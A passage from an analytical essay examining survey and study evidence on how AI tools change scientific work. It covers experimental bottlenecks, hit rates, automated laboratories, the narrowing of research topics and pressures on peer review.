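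*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a design that avoids this. Five evaluators reproduced the results of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences, in 50 attempts. At least one person worked on each paper by hand, and at least one other used an AI agent. This provides the comparison missing from METR's trial, where each task was done only one way, but with five people it is hard to separate the agent's effect from differences in skill. Reproducing a published result is also much easier to time than research with an unknown answer, because it has a known end point.

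## Why experiments and validation become the bottleneck

An hour saved on coding or reading adds to scientific knowledge only if it eventually leads to a tested result. Codreanu and colleagues' questions about obstacles therefore matter as much as their questions about time. The answers suggest that testing now holds back some of the gains from the effort saved.

### What the scientists answered

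Of the 637 respondents, 43.5% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Sina, 24% named physical experiments and data collection as the biggest limit on their research, the most common answer. The share was 30% in the physical sciences and engineering.

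Still, more than half of the scientists did not report that their bottleneck had moved downstream, and about three-quarters named some other main constraint. The difference between 24% and 30% is also small. If physical scientists and engineers made up a fifth of the sample, their figure would have a margin of error of about eight points.

The backlog result is statistically firmer. The share of the sample with growing backlogs was 16 points higher than the share with shrinking ones, and in a random sample of this size that gap would have a margin of error of about six points. But the sample probably overrepresents heavy AI users, whose backlogs of ideas may well grow fastest.

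A bigger problem is that Codreanu and colleagues had no earlier survey to compare with, so they relied on what people remembered about their work two years before (three years for the backlog, according to Sina). Some of the answers might have been the same without AI. A project usually starts with reading and planning and ends with experiments and writing, so a scientist two years into one will often say that the obstacle has moved to a later stage. Others will have just started a new project, which should cancel out part of this effect. Lists of untested ideas also tend to grow even without AI, because an idea takes a minute to write down and can take months to test.

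Experiments were hard to arrange even before AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* acknowledges that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need.

### Three times the ideas, one more test

The slowest stage of a sequential process limits its output. Suppose a laboratory proposes 10 ideas a month and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two. With AI, it proposes 30 a month, and the staff use the time AI saves them to test nine. Ideas have tripled, but tests have risen by only 12.5%, so the backlog now grows by 21 a month. After a year, 252 ideas are waiting instead of 24, and testing them all would take 28 months even if the laboratory proposed no more.

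Testing was this laboratory's bottleneck before AI and still is. The bottleneck moves to testing only if a laboratory was previously short of ideas. For example, a second laboratory might be able to test eight ideas a month but come up with only five. If AI tripled its ideas to 15, it would run eight tests a month, 60% more than before, and testing would become the limit.

So a scientist who correctly says that the bottleneck has moved downstream is describing a gain as well as an obstacle, because something upstream no longer limits the work. Further improvements upstream will now add little, but the one that moved the bottleneck may have added a lot. A growing backlog alone doesn't show such a gain, since the backlog grows in both laboratories.

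### Speeding up part of a project

A different model suits a doctoral student who does every stage in turn. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the project by a factor $s$, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Amdahl's law, which was first applied to computers, is that speeding up one part of a calculation can save no more than the time that part took. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies it to research. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project, then doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

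The result depends heavily on $p$:

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | That part goes twice as fast | 10 times as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

Blekhman's 5% is a pessimistic choice, because AI also helps with code, analysis and writing. In the task dataset behind Anthropic's study of Claude use, data gathering accounts for 28.6% of research time. If everything else took no time, research would go about 3.5 times as fast, so data gathering doesn't seem like much of a bottleneck.

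But that calculation uses working hours, and projects also take calendar time. A biologist may spend 20 minutes feeding a cell culture and then wait a week for it to grow. A survey of working hours would barely register that week, even though it adds substantially to the length of the project. Peer review also adds delays. Blekhman points out that revisions can take years and that even finding willing reviewers now takes months. To estimate when a result will appear, $p$ should be a share of elapsed time, which in experimental fields is probably much lower than the share of hours.

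The two models differ in what happens to the time that AI saves. In the first, ideas and tests depend on separate people or machines, so a theorist who finishes early can't shorten the queue for an electron microscope. In the second, one person does everything and can use time saved on coding to run experiments. Most laboratories fall in between. Sina reports that in many fields scientists spend nearly eight hours a week on experiments and data collection, and the survey respondents put about a fifth of their saved time, or 1.4 hours, into the same work. That would increase the time spent on this work by about a sixth, which is close to the one extra test in the first example. The extra time helps only where the scientist's own time limits how many experiments get done.

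### More ideas can mean better ideas

There is a good reason to doubt that a growing backlog is a problem at all. A laboratory with 30 ideas can afford to be choosier than one with 10. Discoveries depend on two things:

$$\text{discoveries} = \text{tests} \times \text{hit rate}$$

The hit rate is the share of tested ideas that turn out to be right. If AI raises this rate by helping scientists pick better ideas, they could make more discoveries from the same number of tests.

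Suppose that in the first laboratory, one idea in 10 is right. Before testing, the staff call 80% of the right ideas promising, but also 30% of the wrong ones, and they test the promising ideas first. The table shows the average number of discoveries a month with and without this selection. The last column assumes that only 2% of the 20 additional ideas from AI are right.

| | 10 ideas, 8 tests | 30 equally good ideas, 9 tests | 30 ideas, 20 of them poor, 9 tests |
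|---|---|---|---|
| Staff choose at random | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Staff can judge roughly | 0.94 | 2.06 | 1.04 |

If the staff can judge even roughly which ideas to test, discoveries more than double while tests rise by an eighth. The backlog still grows by 21 ideas a month, but most of them are ideas the staff were right not to test. In the last column, the poor ideas cancel nearly all of that gain in discoveries. If the staff also can't tell good ideas from bad, AI cuts their discoveries by almost half.

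The survey can't show which column describes real laboratories, because "we don't specifically look at the quality of these hypotheses," Codreanu told Gamble. Codreanu suspects that most are plausible enough to be worth considering, since scientists put them on a list. That is reasonable, but in the example, 30% of the wrong ideas also look promising.

Protein design offers some of the best evidence that AI can raise hit rates. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Anthropic had Claude design binders for 15 targets, and Claude succeeded with 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Depending on the set-up, 22% to 35% of the designs bound, compared with a typical rate in the field of 10% to 15%, by Anthropic's estimate. At those rates, a laboratory running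 100 tests would get 22 to 35 binders instead of 10 to 15, with no new equipment. Some of the difference may come from the choice of targets, because some proteins are much easier to bind than others. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug.

Google DeepMind gives a more dramatic example, based on much less data. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates, and Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent for generating hypotheses, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring, while neither of Peltz's helped. But if two of the five drugs work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time. The company also had an incentive to pick a case that went well.

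Results on choosing between hypotheses in general are less encouraging. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory discusses a recent test in which language models ranked hypotheses from published work. A method based on the models' confidence did better than asking a model to judge, but neither was close to reliable. DeBardeleben also warns that projects judged one at a time can each look plausible while all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

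That risk grows as a smaller share of candidates is tested. In DeBardeleben's hypothetical search for a material that can survive an extreme environment, AI agents generate 10,000 candidates and simulations reduce them to 40. The programme can make six of these but has instrument time to measure only two. If the simulations share an error, both measurements may be wasted, and the 9,960 rejected candidates may include the best one. DeBardeleben suggests reserving some laboratory time for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the other experiments. These lower the hit rate in the short run, so a laboratory that judged itself only by its hit rate would have little reason to run them.

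### Where a computer can do the testing

In mathematics and parts of computer science, testing can run on the same computers that generate the ideas. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields "can close the entire loop in silico", meaning inside a computer. An agent proposes an answer, a program checks it, and the agent tries again within seconds.

The degree–diameter problem, a small field, shows how quickly this can go. It asks for the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of connections and can reach any other point in a limited number of steps. A computer can check a proposed network very quickly. Mathematicians keep a public table of the best known networks for 126 versions of the problem. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records between the start of 2026 and 7 October, in 80 of the 126 entries. The table's history is incomplete, and nobody has shown how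 many of the records came from AI.

In September 2026, as many as 10,000 OpenAI agents found a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked it. A month later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model it had given about 4,000 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and many of the proofs were in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

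Mathematicians still have to read the proofs that AI produces. Thang Luong, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, predicts "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

Sina compares this to the backlog of untested hypotheses, but people can build on a correctly stated theorem once a computer has checked it, even before anyone understands the proof. The backlog in mathematics therefore delays understanding, which matters a great deal to mathematicians. In biology, nobody can safely build on a hypothesis about a protein while it is still waiting to be tested, because it may be false.

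Computational fields have physical limits too. Codreanu mentions access to computing power, the cost of large simulations, and the supply of good data and benchmarks. In AI research, experiments are training runs, and a laboratory can run only as many as its chips allow. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's figures for August 2026, when its researchers used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work per human working day and ran a record number of experiments each. OpenAI had also bought more computing power, which may explain part of that record.

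### Where it can't

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that biomedicine is different because each test is slow, expensive, and often only partly informative. If a drug candidate has no effect on cells in a dish, the idea may be wrong, the dose may have been too low, or the cells may differ from those in a patient. An AI that learns from these tests therefore gets few results, they arrive late, and some are misleading.

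A well-known success of Co-Scientist illustrates this bottleneck. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist in 2024, it returned five possible explanations within two days, and the first matched the team's own unpublished conclusion. Google DeepMind says the insight would have saved the team years. That may well be true, but someone would still have had to run the experiments that distinguish the first explanation from the other four.

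Protein design shows the same imbalance on a shorter timescale. Designing a new binder used to take months per target. Specialized models cut this to weeks or days of expert work, and general models such as Claude now help with much of it. Testing the designs in the lab still takes weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*.

Many sciences fall between mathematics and wet-laboratory work with chemicals and living material. An astronomer can test some ideas against archived observations, and AI can make that very fast. Other ideas require time on a heavily booked telescope, and nobody can observe a one-off event again. Some of the 25% of respondents whose backlogs shrank may already have the data they need and an AI that can write the analysis. A climate scientist or an engineer can also rule out ideas with a simulation, but only where earlier measurements have shown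 that the simulation is accurate.

DeBardeleben considers the objection that checking and choosing also take reasoning, so if AI makes reasoning easier, it should make them easier too. DeBardeleben partly accepts this, but replies that a model can't supply a measurement nobody has made. That reply holds for any single experiment. Over a whole programme, better reasoning can still help a laboratory design experiments that rule out more explanations at once, which reduces the number of measurements it needs.

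### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

The most direct way to ease the bottleneck is to let AI run experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this with GPT-5 on cell-free protein synthesis and published the results in February 2026. The method makes proteins in a mixture of molecular machinery taken from cells instead of in living cells. The mixture has dozens of possible ingredients that affect one another, so finding a cheap recipe takes a lot of trial and error.

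Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how the system worked:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of experiments, each with 78 recipes in four copies.
2. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out.
3. Ginkgo's robots in Boston mixed the ingredients, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein they had made.
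4. GPT-5 received the data, wrote notes on what it had found and designed the next round.

After six rounds in six months, the best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and the yield rose by 27%. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different recipes, while OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives more than 36,000. Either number is far more than a team could have tested by hand in that time.

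People did more than the word "autonomous" suggests, including preparing the reagents and loading the machines. When GPT-5 noted in its first round that identical reactions were giving very different results, staff reformulated several ingredients, and the typical variation fell to 17%. They also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed and, after the third round, switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract.

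The largest improvement came in the next round, when GPT-5 also received internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model's reasoning. The experiment also had no comparison group, such as human experts or a standard optimization program using the same robots. The $422 record comes from reactions that the team ran by hand in small tubes. In the robots' plates, the same recipe yielded less than a tenth as much protein.

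So the project eased the bottleneck for one kind of experiment that suits robots very well. Every test used the same equipment, took about a day and produced a machine-readable number. OpenAI acknowledges that the project covered only one protein and one system, and still needed experienced people.

### Anthropic's laboratory

Anthropic instead hired biologists. In mid-September 2026, its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed that the company had built a wet laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area (Reuters, *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, 2026). Anthropic wants AI agents to search DNA databases for unknown families of proteins and propose what these proteins do, so that its scientists can test the proposals.

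A week later, Anthropic reported the first result in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Claude agents had found an unusual group of enzymes in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that became the basis of gene editing. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the discovery was soon in dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a biologist in Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years.

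The enzymes' function is still unknown, regardless of who found them first. About 950 agents took part in the search, and adding agents can make a database search faster. But finding out what an enzyme does inside a virus takes experiments. People do all of the laboratory work, and Anthropic's laboratory has the same limits as any other.

Most laboratory instruments can't communicate with each other, and setting them up to work together takes weeks or months of specialist effort. In August 2026, Anthropic began testing a common standard that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and liquid-handling machines. If the standard catches on, more laboratories could automate the equipment they already own, but the experiments themselves would take as long as before.

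### A national network of cloud laboratories

The largest public effort comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In July 2026, it awarded $380 million over four years to 20 teams that will build automated laboratories for outside scientists to use over the internet. The Astera Institute, a philanthropic organization, is adding at least $20 million. The laboratories will cover several areas of biology, chemistry, materials and electronics.

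One of them, at Northwestern University, will make and test proteins. A user describes what a protein should do, AI models propose designs, and robots build and test those that pass a safety review. Northwestern Engineering's *AI-Directed Protein-Engineering Cloud Lab Receives $20 Million from NSF* (2026) gives a target of more than 300,000 proteins in four years. That is about 200 a day, with at most $67 of grant money for each. The laboratory will use cell-free synthesis, the technique that GPT-5 made cheaper, so savings on ingredients could matter a good deal at this scale.

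These are plans, and the network has no results yet. Another of the 20 laboratories, PoLARIS, expects to eventually run up to 300 experiments a day, according to Globus, which provides its software. It aims to run its first fully autonomous experiments within 18 months and open to outside users by the end of its second year, in 2028. By then, AI models will have changed a great deal and the backlog will have had two more years to grow.

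James Zou, the Stanford scientist who builds AI systems for research, doubts that such laboratories can do most kinds of experiment. He told Hall that they can automate "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, and robots that handle real materials raise safety problems that software does not. DeBardeleben expects the greatest benefit where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardized, as they can in the OpenAI project and the plans at Northwestern. A study of how a drug affects ageing mice cannot be standardized in this way, and automating it would not make the mice age faster.

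### Google DeepMind's proposals

In *Conjecture Machines*, Google DeepMind urges governments and science funders to invest in existing public laboratories and open them up, for example by renting bench space or machine time to researchers with a prediction to test. It also calls for public money for automated laboratories, which it expects to cost more than any single institution can afford. These would work like the US national laboratories, where outside scientists apply for time on shared equipment. The essay cites $100 million from NSF as a good early effort. Awards made in July 2026 have since nearly quadrupled that figure.

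Google is paying for some testing itself. It has a wet laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, and it funds independent scientists to test hypotheses they develop with Co-Scientist.

Google DeepMind would benefit from all this, because cheaper testing makes a tool that generates hypotheses more valuable. DeBardeleben's employer would also benefit, because it owns the kind of facilities that would become more important. Their argument may be right, but the survey offers only modest support for spending on this scale. It shows that many scientists have more ideas than they can test, but this would justify new laboratories only if the untested ideas are good enough. In the example above, the laboratory left most of its ideas untested and lost little as a result.

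Opening existing facilities is probably a better first step than building robots, because it is quicker and helps with experiments that robots can't do. The added capacity depends on how much equipment stands idle, since renting out time on a fully booked instrument only changes who has to wait.

The essay also covers peer review, which can delay a result as long as the experiments can. Scientists now use AI to write more papers and grant applications, and polished writing no longer helps reviewers pick out the strong ones. Britain's Medical Research Council has gone back to interviewing shortlisted applicants. Google DeepMind proposes letting reviewers use AI agents too, starting with more objective tasks such as finding errors. Some reviewers already use them secretly, despite bans on doing so.

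## Whether AI steers scientists towards safer questions

Scientists with a growing backlog of ideas have to choose which to pursue, and respondents' answers about how AI affects that choice seem to conflict. According to Sina, more than 60% said AI was making research broader and more ambitious. Most also reported more insights from other disciplines. But nearly half said AI encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky ones.

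### Ambitious fields, cautious projects

Codreanu told Gamble that AI helps scientists bring together literature from several disciplines, which can inspire a broader and more ambitious vision for a field. At the same time, Codreanu said, scientists are drawn to some kinds of problem more than others when they choose their own next project.

The survey questions partly support this explanation. According to Gamble, respondents were describing their fields when they answered about breadth and ambition, but their own work when they answered about safety. An astronomer can believe without contradiction that astronomy is becoming more ambitious while she reanalyses an old sky survey. Sina describes all the answers as being about the respondents' own research. If that is right, this explanation is less useful.

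Even then, the answers would be compatible, because research can draw on more disciplines without becoming riskier. An ecologist might learn from an AI that radiologists have a good method for finding small objects in images, and use it to count birds in photographs she already has. Her work would then draw on another discipline and still be very safe. Some respondents must have given both answers, at least 7% of the sample if the shares were 60% and 47%.

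A field's research consists of the projects its members choose, so Codreanu's explanation leaves it unclear who is carrying out the more ambitious agenda if half of them choose safer projects. Respondents may have been describing what they now think is possible rather than what anyone is doing.

Individual scientists can also broaden their work while their field becomes more concentrated. Suppose ten scientists each study a different topic. AI lets each of them take on a second, and they all choose the same new topic because it has the best data. Each scientist now studies twice as many topics, but the field has gone from ten topics to only eleven, and half of its projects are on the same one. A survey of these scientists would show that everyone's research had broadened.

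The answer about safety is probably the more credible of the two. Scientists like to think of themselves as ambitious, so few would want to admit that a tool has made them more cautious. The online panel probably overrepresented AI enthusiasts, who had even less reason to admit this.

### Why effort flows to data-rich questions

Sina says the safer projects have plentiful data, clear standards of success and results that are fairly easy to check, and compares favouring them to the streetlight effect. The name comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he dropped them elsewhere.

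AI can steer scientists towards safer questions without making them more timid. In the invented example below, a scientist chooses between a project that uses existing data and a riskier one that needs new measurements. AI speeds up both projects, but the first much more.

| | Existing data | New measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 15% |
| Value if it succeeds | 1 | 8 |
| Expected value | 0.9 | 1.2 |
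| Duration without AI | 12 months | 12 months |
| Expected value per year without AI | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Duration with AI | 6 months | 10 months |
| Expected value per year with AI | 1.8 | 1.44 |

The risky project is the better choice without AI, but AI improves the safe project enough to overtake it, even though the risky one improves too. The scientist is right to switch, and science gets more value per year from her work. Any harm would come later and affect other people. New measurements often give other scientists something to work on, and the table does not include that benefit.

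The same reasoning can favour risk where results are easy to check. A mathematician whose AI can attempt a famous problem overnight loses very little if the attempt fails. Work that is easy to check isn't always incremental, either. OpenAI's agents proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations that a computer could easily check and that was among the most ambitious in mathematics. Some of the respondents who reported taking more risks may work in fields where checking is this easy.

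AI can also draw scientists to less-studied questions by creating data where there was little before. After AlphaFold supplied predicted structures for almost every known protein, Hill and Stein found that research shifted towards proteins whose structures nobody had solved by experiment.

### What 41 million papers show about breadth

In the largest study of narrowing, Hao and colleagues found that AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. They measured range with SPECTER 2.0, a language model that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers with and without AI and compared how much of the space each batch spanned. The AI batches were narrower in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

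They also found that how much scientists used AI on a topic had almost nothing to do with the topic's popularity, its impact or how highly funders ranked it. It was related to the availability of data, which fits the streetlight explanation well.

Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Some papers in these groups were very similar but did not cite each other, which suggests duplicated work. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* calls such topics "lonely crowds".

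However, the work that builds on a single AI paper covers 3.46% more ground than the work that builds on a non-AI paper. The narrowing therefore seems to come from where AI projects start rather than from the work that follows them.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 4.63%. First, AI papers share a method, and almost any group of papers that share a method, such as those that use electron microscopes, would probably cover less ground than the rest of science. Second, AI papers use many of the same words and cite many of the same technical works. SPECTER 2.0 learned partly from citations, so it may place two AI papers close together even if one is about earthquakes and the other about tumours. The comparison with other papers also can't show that science as a whole has narrowed, especially when AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total.

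### The same investigator, with more and less AI

Most of those papers predate chatbots. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied LLMs directly, in grant applications. They obtained confidential proposals from two large US universities, including unsuccessful ones, and combined them with all public awards from 2021 to 2025 by NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

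The method had three steps:

1. They estimated how much of each abstract an LLM had written or edited. To learn the difference, they compared the words in abstracts from 2021 with the words in versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten.
2. They measured how far each abstract lay from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year, and ranked it against the other abstracts of its year.
3. They compared each investigator's proposals with that investigator's other proposals, so that lasting differences between people could not explain the result.

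An investigator's work was less distinctive when an LLM wrote more of the abstract. Going from low to high LLM use (the 25th to the 75th percentile) lowered an NSF award's distinctiveness rank by about five percentile points and an NIH award's by about four. An award at the 50th percentile would drop to about the 45th or 46th. The shift is small, but it appeared at both agencies, in proposals as well as awards.

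To test whether LLMs just make different ideas sound alike, Qian and colleagues measured the 2021 abstracts again after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them. The average distinctiveness hardly changed, which suggests that the ideas themselves had moved closer to earlier awards. This is a good test, and no similar test addresses the concern about shared vocabulary in the study of 41 million papers. But newer models may change a text more than GPT-3.5 did, for instance by suggesting a different aim.

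At NIH, high LLM use was associated with a funding probability about four percentage points higher and about 5% more publications, but no clear increase in highly cited papers. At NSF, LLM use had no detectable association with funding or publications. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) quotes Qian's guess that reviewers may reward incremental projects that look easy to carry out and likely to yield several papers.

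Comparing proposals by the same investigator does not show that the LLM caused the change. A scientist may write a bold proposal herself because she cares about it, and let an LLM draft the routine continuation of an old project. The routine proposal would be less distinctive even without the LLM. Qian and colleagues say that their results are correlations.

### Which AI ideas scientists would adopt

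AI could also narrow research by proposing dull ideas, or scientists could narrow it by picking the dull ones. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences and extracted the question behind each one. They gave 26 LLMs these questions, without the authors' own hypotheses, and asked for new hypotheses. They then sent each author the five most different suggestions and asked them to rate each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as their willingness to adopt it. 6,749 scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings.

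Models that answer immediately tended to give similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, gave more varied ones. But all the models rarely proposed that something has *no* effect. Human scientists didn't propose this often either, but they did so more often than any of the models.

The scientists themselves leaned towards safer ideas. When they rated an idea one point higher for probability, their willingness to adopt it rose by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for an extra point for novelty. They would therefore be about 0.26 points less willing, on average, to adopt an idea that scored three points higher for novelty but two points lower for probability. The preference for probable ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment is expensive. Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, even after Bao and colleagues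 accounted for the quality ratings.

This is weaker evidence of timidity than it looks. Scientists who want to make discoveries should care whether an idea is true, and a novel idea that is probably false may not be worth a year's work. The authors had also often just tested their own hypothesis on the same question. If it was right, they had good reason to rate similar ideas as probable. The study also did not have them rate other people's ideas in the same way, so it can't show that they are more cautious with AI than without it.

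The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The study's tools and test subjects include the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, from OpenAI, and DeepSeek R1, all released in 2025. Torres (2026), in *No. 030*, describes a newer benchmark, TasteVal, on which frontier models now design experiments better than a baseline set by 24 human experts. Scores roughly tripled in less than a year. TasteVal doesn't test imagination, but results about which ideas models can't produce may still go out of date quickly, while findings about scientists' own preferences will probably last.

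Bao and colleagues also analysed about 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts reporting at least one finding of "no effect" had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In medicine, the range of topics first grew and then shrank. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed, but the wave of COVID-19 research also began to recede in late 2022, which could have changed both the topics and the kinds of result that medical journals published.

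### Where the studies disagree

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, report more favourable results. They identified which funded and unfunded proposals to a large international funding agency included plans to use AI, and for what purpose, then linked the proposals to budgets, teams and later publications. Projects with AI had larger teams, spent more of their money on people and covered a broader set of tasks, especially in developing ideas and running experiments. Their scientific results were modestly better, and the improvement was concentrated among the most successful projects.

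A broader set of *tasks* is compatible with a narrower set of *topics*. A project might add image analysis and a new experiment while studying the same protein as everyone else. On two other points, however, the studies seem to contradict one another:

- **Team size.** Hosseinioun and colleagues find larger teams with AI, while Hao and colleagues find 1.33 fewer authors per paper, a drop of about 19%. Both could be true if a large project splits its work into several papers with a few authors each.
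- **The best work.** Hosseinioun and colleagues find the gains near the top, while Qian and colleagues find additional NIH papers but no clear increase in highly cited ones. The two studies measure different things, since one looks for AI in the research plan and the other for an LLM's writing style in the abstract. A team can use AI to analyse brain scans and write every word of its proposal by hand.

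The studies that find narrowing overlap in authorship and method, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies. James Evans, who is affiliated with the University of Chicago and Google, is an author of both the 41-million-paper study and the rating study. Those two and the grant study all use SPECTER 2.0 to measure how similar papers or proposals are, so a flaw in that model could affect all three.

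None of this work shows that AI causes scientists to choose safer questions, because in every case the scientists decided whether and how to use it. The grant study comes closest, since it rules out fixed differences between people as an explanation and tests whether writing style explains the result. Together with the survey, it makes it more likely than not that AI pulls scientists modestly towards familiar, data-rich questions, but the evidence for a large pull is poor.

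### Weak papers and tired reviewers

If AI makes safe projects quicker to finish, it should also lead to more papers that need review. Scientists in the Google survey worried about low-quality papers and the workload of peer review and validation, according to David Ramel's article in Campus Technology. Other sources give some idea of how the literature has actually changed.

AI-written text has become common. Torres cites a study of 226,000 US science and engineering dissertations that found AI-generated writing in 29% of those filed in 2026, compared with almost none before 2023. But a good dissertation can contain AI-written sentences, so the increase is weak evidence about quality.

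Submissions have also grown rapidly in some places. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before. The committee that oversees reviewing tripled to 28,000 people, so the number of papers per member fell from roughly 1.6 to 1.0. The conference found enough people, but many of them must have been newcomers. Verma notes that early-career researchers already do much of the world's peer review, nearly always without pay.

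AI research is also growing quickly as a field, so chatbots can't account for all of these papers. A journal editor quoted in Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* says that reviewers have been harder to recruit since the pandemic, which began more than two years before ChatGPT came out. The same article says that low-quality papers from paper mills, which sell authorship of fake or worthless studies, are a growing burden on preprint servers and on fields from cancer research to nutrition. AI probably helped to write many of these papers.

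AI can also help reviewers, although it is better at finding errors than at judging whether an idea is worth pursuing. In October 2026 Google released Deep Review, which looks for mathematical errors, gaps in logic and unsupported claims. Torres reports that an earlier version found 26 of 29 known errors in proofs, while a single request to Gemini found 16. The earlier version also sometimes objected to correct proofs. In the rating study, no LLM's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores, and the models gave most ideas similar, fairly good marks. An AI reviewer that scored ideas this way would be poor at picking out either bold ideas or bad ones. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, also raises the problem of authors who try to deceive the software.

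Human reviewers set a low standard for comparison, because peer review was unreliable even before AI put more pressure on it. Bao and colleagues took pairs of papers submitted to the same conference, from 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025, and checked whether two sets of reviewers preferred the same paper. They did so 61% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

### Pressure to publish

In July 2026 Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, argued in an editorial that AI was making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive. Zhao Bin (2026) replied in *AI在科学出版中并非更慢更差更贵* that AI had only made it easier to cut corners, and that the real cause was a system in which scientists must publish or lose their careers. Bresnahan (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs and the work of science* that the number of papers a scientist published was a poor measure of their contribution long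 before LLMs.

The same argument applies to safe questions. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* points out that scientists with a few years to earn a permanent post can't risk spending them on an uncertain idea. It cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 69% of scientists said that projects expected to give quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. The survey dates from 2015, before scientists were using LLMs, so LLMs can't have caused the problem.

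Incentives may also explain why scientists use AI even when they doubt that it improves their research. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of those in the United States thought AI would improve the quality of their work. One incentive may be career advancement. Hao and colleagues estimate that junior scientists who use AI take an average of 7.33 years to become project leaders, compared with 8.70 years for those who don't, though part of this gap may arise because more capable scientists are more likely to use AI.

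But long-standing incentives can't by themselves explain a recent change. In the example of the two projects, the scientist's incentives stayed the same, and she switched because AI made the safe project faster. A system that rewards publishing more papers per year would make her switch sooner, so incentives and AI probably reinforce each other.

The grant study offers a rough test of whether scientists write more conventional proposals only because funders reward them. If so, the shift should be weaker at an agency that does not reward such proposals. LLM use was associated with less distinctive proposals at both NIH and NSF, but with more funding only at NIH. Funding rewards therefore do not explain the shift at NSF, unless applicants there wrongly expect reviewers to prefer familiar ideas.

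## From time saved to economic growth

The survey respondents who save time with AI save an average of 6.9 hours a week. The study's authors hope that AI in science will eventually raise living standards, and four steps connect the two:

1. AI saves scientists time.
2. Scientists put that time back into research.
3. More research leads to more discoveries and useful ideas.
4. Those ideas make workers more productive, and the economy grows.

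Codreanu and colleagues measured the first two steps by asking scientists about them. They did not count discoveries, and they took the link from discovery to growth from earlier economic research. Codreanu is cautious about the third step, telling Gamble that scientists clearly find AI helpful in parts of their jobs, but that large effects on discovery also depend on many other things inside and outside their workflow.

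### How ideas grow

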